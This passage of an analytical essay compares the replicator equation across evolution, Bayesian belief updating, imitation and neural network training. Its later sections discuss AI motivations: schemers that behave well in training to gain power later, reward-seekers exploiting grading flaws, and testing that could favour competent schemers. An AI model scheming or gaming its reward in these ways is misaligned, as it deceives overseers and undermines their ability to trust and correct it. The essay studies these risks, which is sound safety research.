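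Frank states that his law is a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. The law divides any change in a set of parameters into a force that improves performance, a metric that rescales the force, a bias such as momentum, and random noise. In a population, the metric is the covariance of traits among individuals. In Newton's method, a standard technique for finding the maximum of a function, the metric comes from the function's curvature at one point. Frank shows that the same terms describe both a population's average and a single list of parameters, so the law covers natural selection, Bayesian updating and the gradient methods that train neural networks. This range makes the law useful for comparing algorithms, but it also means that fitting the law is not evidence that a process involves a population.

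Borgstede and Eggert (2021), in *The formal foundation of an evolutionary theory of reinforcement*, make a more specific use of Price's equation. William Baum had applied it in 2017 to behaviours in successive periods, treating the earlier ones as parents of the later ones. Borgstede and Eggert object that this does not fully explain how parent behaviours produce offspring behaviours. In their own model only organisms reproduce and die. An organism that survives counts as its own offspring, and any change in its behaviour belongs to Price's second term. Applying the equation again, this time to the periods of one organism's life, they obtain

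w Δb = β Cov(p, b) + δ

Here b is the time the organism spends on a behaviour, w is its evolutionary fitness, and p is the amount of something that predicts w, such as food. The slope β measures how strongly p predicts w, and δ stands for all other influences. If a bird finds more seed on days when it spends longer at a feeder, the first term increases the time it spends there, and the effect is larger if seed matters more for survival and reproduction.

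The equation alone does not predict that the bird will do this, since δ could cancel the first term. The prediction depends on the model's assumption that animals adjust their behaviour in line with such predictors. Borgstede's account of reinforcer value connects learning to evolution through function. The value of spending a little more time on a behaviour equals the expected effect of that extra time on evolutionary fitness, whatever mechanism the animal uses. On this account, natural selection could explain why food rewards a bird even if the bird's learning involves no selection.

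### Beliefs and imitation

Bayes' rule for revising beliefs leads to the replicator equation without reproduction or reward. Let pᵢ be the probability of hypothesis i before some evidence arrives, and Lᵢ the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. If L̄ is the average of Lᵢ weighted by pᵢ, then

pᵢ becomes pᵢLᵢ / L̄

change in pᵢ = pᵢ (Lᵢ − L̄) / L̄

The second line has the same form as the limit of the Moran process, with one step for each piece of evidence. Suppose a doctor thinks that a patient has one of three illnesses, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A test gives a positive result in 20, 60 and 40 per cent of patients with these illnesses, respectively. After a positive result, the probabilities are 0.28, 0.50 and 0.22. The doctor now thinks the second illness is more likely and the first less likely, but the patient's illness has not changed.

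When all payoffs are visible, exponential weights is the same calculation, with exp(αuᵢ) in place of Lᵢ. Anyone who counts exponential weights as selection because it follows the replicator equation would therefore have to count the doctor's reasoning as selection too.

Imitation is closer to biological selection because people do copy actions from one another. In *Why Imitate, and if so, How?* (Schlag, 1994), each person sees the action and payoff of one other person after every round and decides whether to switch. People know only the range of possible payoffs and remember only the latest round. Schlag looked for rules that never lower a person's expected payoff, whatever the game or the others' actions, provided the others do not change their actions at the same time.

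The rule of copying anyone who did better fails this test. Suppose a safe action always yields 0.5, and a risky one yields 0.6 with probability 0.7 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.42. A safe player who observes a risky one will see a higher payoff and switch 70 per cent of the time, while a risky player who observes a safe one will switch only 30 per cent of the time, so the risky action spreads despite its lower average payoff.

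Schlag's preferred rule is to copy a better-paid person with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs. If k is the constant of proportionality, a safe player who observes a risky one switches with probability 0.7 × 0.1k = 0.07k, and a risky player who observes a safe one switches with probability 0.3 × 0.5k = 0.15k. The better action gains. In general, the average net flow from action j to action i is k xᵢxⱼ(uᵢ − uⱼ), and adding this up over all the other actions gives

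expected change in xᵢ = k xᵢ (uᵢ − ū)

Schlag proved that in the short run, with high probability, a large population approximately follows a discrete version of the replicator equation. The random events average out over many people instead of many trials.

| Process | Many individuals at once? | What is copied? |
|---|---|---|
| Asexual reproduction | Yes | The parent's type |
| Proportional imitation | Yes | One person's action, by another person |
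| Cross's rule | Not necessarily | Depends on how the learner stores its tendencies |
| Bayesian updating | No | Nothing |

All of these follow some form of the replicator equation, so the equation cannot identify a process as selection.

The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff argued in 2011 that this creates a dilemma for social scientists who borrow evolutionary game theory. They can seldom interpret the spread of a strategy as the reproduction of the people who use it. If they appeal to imitation, they have to model comparisons between different people's payoffs, and it is often unclear what such comparisons mean. They can avoid the comparisons by reinterpreting both what spreads and why, but then they can no longer describe the model as natural selection. Börgers and Sarin's learner is an example of the last option. It responds only to its own payoffs, so no comparison between people is needed,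 and no strategy passes from one individual to another.

### Genes as learners

In 2014, Erick Chastain and co-authors started from an undisputed case of natural selection, sexually reproducing populations under weak selection, and arrived at a learning algorithm. In the simplest version, each organism carries one variant of each gene. Sexual reproduction keeps shuffling the variants, so if selection is weak, the variants of different genes occur together almost at random.

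Let an organism's fitness be 1 + s times an advantage that depends on its combination of variants, where s is small. If uᵢ is the average advantage of organisms that carry variant i of some gene, and ū is the average over the whole population, the variant's share changes each generation as follows:

xᵢ becomes xᵢ (1 + s uᵢ) / (1 + s ū)

This is multiplicative weights with a step size of s. Each gene corresponds to a player, its variants to the player's actions, and the variants' shares to the probabilities of choosing those actions. All the genes receive the same payoff, the fitness of the organisms that carry them.

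The coordination game from the section on maximization illustrates this. Suppose two genes each have variants A and B, and an organism's advantage equals the payoff in that game, which is 1 with A at both genes, 0.5 with B at both, and 0 otherwise. If A starts with a 20 per cent share at each gene, B takes over at both, just as both players came to choose B. The population ends up with half the possible advantage.

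If the same organisms reproduced asexually, the 4 per cent with A at both genes would have offspring like themselves and take over. The replicator equation describes the asexual case too, but with whole organisms as the types. To predict the outcome, one therefore has to know what is passed on intact as well as the payoffs.

Chastain and co-authors also found that the shares of each gene's variants balance accumulated payoff against diversity, as an exponential-weights learner's choice probabilities do. This result supports calling evolution a kind of learning as much as Börgers and Sarin's result supports calling learning a kind of evolution.

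### What training could select

Researchers who describe neural network training as selection may mean selection among outputs, among tendencies inside a network, or among whole networks. Börgers and Sarin's theorem applies only to selection among outputs, which correspond to the theorem's actions. Even then, training matches the replicator equation only if it uses the natural gradient and the output probabilities can change independently.

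A batch of eight outputs from a language model looks more like a population than a single Cross trial does, because the outputs exist together and a grader compares them. But after an ordinary policy-gradient update, the outputs are no longer used, and the model generates new ones from its changed parameters. STaR comes closer to copying because it trains a model to reproduce its own correct solutions.

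### Selection among tendencies inside a network

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris apply the idea of selection to cognitive patterns, their term for computations inside the network that influence an AI's actions. One of their examples, taken from Alex Turner, is a pattern that makes a robot reach for trash when trash is near the centre of its view. Training selects a pattern if the behaviour it causes increases the pattern's influence, which in simple reinforcement learning means that the behaviour earns reward.

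Mallen and Shlegeris then ask which motivations would gain the most influence. A fitness-seeker wants reward, or something else closely tied to its own selection. A schemer has a long-term goal and behaves well in training so that it will have power later. A mixture of narrow motivations, such as passing tests in coding tasks and pleasing the grader in conversations, can earn just as much reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes these possibilities as central but not exhaustive. As in the toy model of competing motives, reward alone does not determine which of them a network will have, so Mallen and Shlegeris add a prior. It covers everything else that makes a motivation more or less likely, such as its simplicity or how common it was after pretraining on text.

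Mallen and Shlegeris compare selection during training with Bayesian inference, and the comparison is exact under the replicator equation. Training adds the difference in two patterns' average rewards, multiplied by time, to the log ratio of their probabilities. Bayes' rule adds the log ratio of two hypotheses' likelihoods to the log ratio of their probabilities. Mallen and Shlegeris warn against expecting only the patterns with the highest reward, because training stops before selection outweighs the prior.

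However, patterns in a real network may not follow the replicator equation. Suppose two patterns push a network towards the same action, and the log-odds of that action are the sum of their strengths, 3 and 1. If each strength is a single parameter, ordinary gradient training adds the same amount to both, so when the sum has tripled to 12, the strengths are 7 and 5. Suppose instead that each strength is the product of two equal parameters, one for detecting the situation and one for triggering the action. Each strength then grows in proportion to its current size, so when the sum reaches 12, the strengths are 9 and 3.

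Only the second network preserves the ratio between equally rewarded patterns, as the replicator equation would. The two networks would behave identically in training, but if a new situation activated only the weaker pattern, its strength would be 5 in one network and 3 in the other. Mallen and Shlegeris say they assume an idealized policy gradient in which reward alone explains influence. Even under that assumption, how fast a pattern gains influence depends on how the network implements it.

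### Whether training produces a desire for reward

Mallen and Shlegeris wrote partly in response to a disagreement about whether training by reward produces an AI that wants reward. Turner argues that it generally does not, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and these are usually about the task. A robot rewarded for putting trash away was probably processing information about trash at the time, so training strengthens its tendency to deal with trash.

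Cross's rule fits this description of the mechanism, since the learner neither predicts its payoff nor aims at it. Selection cannot separate motives that earn the same reward, so the equations also weigh against the argument that training must produce a reward-seeker because it selects for reward. Similarly, evolution favoured reproductive success but produced people who want many other things.

But reward-seeking need not remain rare under these equations. Suppose a flaw in the grading affects 5 per cent of tasks. On these tasks, a reward-seeking pattern receives a reward of 1 and a pattern aimed at doing the task well receives 0. On all other tasks they receive the same reward, so their average rewards differ by 0.05. If the reward-seeking pattern starts out one-thousandth as common as the other, the two become equally common under the replicator equation after (ln 1000)/0.05, or about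 138, units of time. With a step size of 0.01, that is about 13,800 trials.

This calculation requires the reward-seeking pattern to exist at the start of training and the network to act on it sometimes. Pretraining on human text, which discusses rewards and how to get them, makes the first condition more plausible. The second is less certain. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish training without learning certain forms of cheating that would have earned more reward, because the models never tried them. They also describe an AI that is penalized early for a crude form of cheating and so never discovers a subtle form that would have succeeded. This resembles lock-in, which the replicator equation leaves out. Mallen and Shlegeris say that if the order of events matters this much, their model will not help much in predicting motivations.

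In a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen concedes a larger omission. An AI might reflect on its own motivations and change them, which could matter more than selection. AIs could also pass ideas to one another through shared memory, much as human culture spreads motivations that ancestral selection does not explain. Shared memory would be a more literal case of selection than gradient training, because AIs could copy its entries and some could spread further than others.

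### Selection among whole networks

Genetic algorithms select among whole networks, and Lewontin's conditions apply to them directly. *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?* (Whitelam, 2026) analyses a version in which a program makes M randomly mutated copies of a network and keeps the best copy if it improves on the original. Whitelam shows that for small mutations this amounts to a form of noisy gradient descent with a limited step size.

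A small mutation changes the network's error only through its component in the direction of the gradient. Suppose the program makes ten copies of the network and gives each parameter a random change with standard deviation σ. The best copy will have moved about 1.54σ downhill on average, however steep the slope is. In a network with a million parameters, it will also have moved about 1,000σ in directions that hardly affect the error. Whitelam's result connects selection with gradient training independently of the replicator equation, because the process keeps only one network at a time and so has no population shares to follow.

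Developers also select among AI systems when they release some models and abandon others. *The Selfish Machine* examines the worry that this selection would make AIs selfish, since natural selection is ruthlessly competitive and cooperation evolves only under specific conditions. The replicator equation favours types with higher payoffs, whether or not they are selfish. A commercial model's payoff depends on the developer's tests and the customers' choices. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that testing can select for the intended motivations but can also favour competent schemers, which try to pass so that they will be released.

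Steven Byrnes and Quintin Pope both object to a different kind of argument, which treats biological evolution as a precedent for AI training. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes distinguishes an inner algorithm, such as a network that plays Pac-Man, from the outer algorithm that edits it. In human evolution, the outer algorithm is natural selection and the inner one is the brain, which is itself a learning algorithm. Byrnes expects people to design an advanced AI's learning algorithm directly, as they designed the standard ones in use, without needing a process like evolution to find it.

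Human abilities grew enormously in a very short time by evolutionary standards, and some researchers expect an equally sudden jump during AI training. Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that evolution had an unusual handicap. The animals of one generation perform many billions of steps of learning, but what they learned is lost when they die, and only a slight change in the balance of inherited traits carries over, whereas a neural network keeps what it has learned from one training step to the next.

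The equations in earlier sections give a measure of how small that change can be. Suppose animals learn by the replicator equation, and a gene raises the probability that they choose the best action at birth from 0.5 to 0.6. The regret formula implies that the gene adds at most ln(0.6/0.5), or about 0.18, to an animal's total payoff, however long it lives. If the best action has a payoff of 0.6 per unit of time and life lasts 1,000 units, the gain is about 0.03 per cent. Animals without the gene soon learn the same behaviour, so selection for the inborn habit is weak.

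Pope's contrast is too sharp in one respect, because animals pass on some of what they learn by teaching and imitation. Humans do this on a large scale through culture, and Pope's explanation of the jump in human abilities depends on how little animals could pass on before then. How much they did pass on is an empirical question that can't be settled from the equations.

Pope later restated his objection in an exchange that followed *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution provides no evidence*. He had invented a carmaker called EVO-Inc to show that two situations can look alike but have entirely different causes, in which case the outcome of one is no evidence about the other. Following the same replicator equation doesn't establish that two processes have similar causes, because they can still differ in what they store and pass on. The disagreement over evolution and AI training is mostly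 about those differences.
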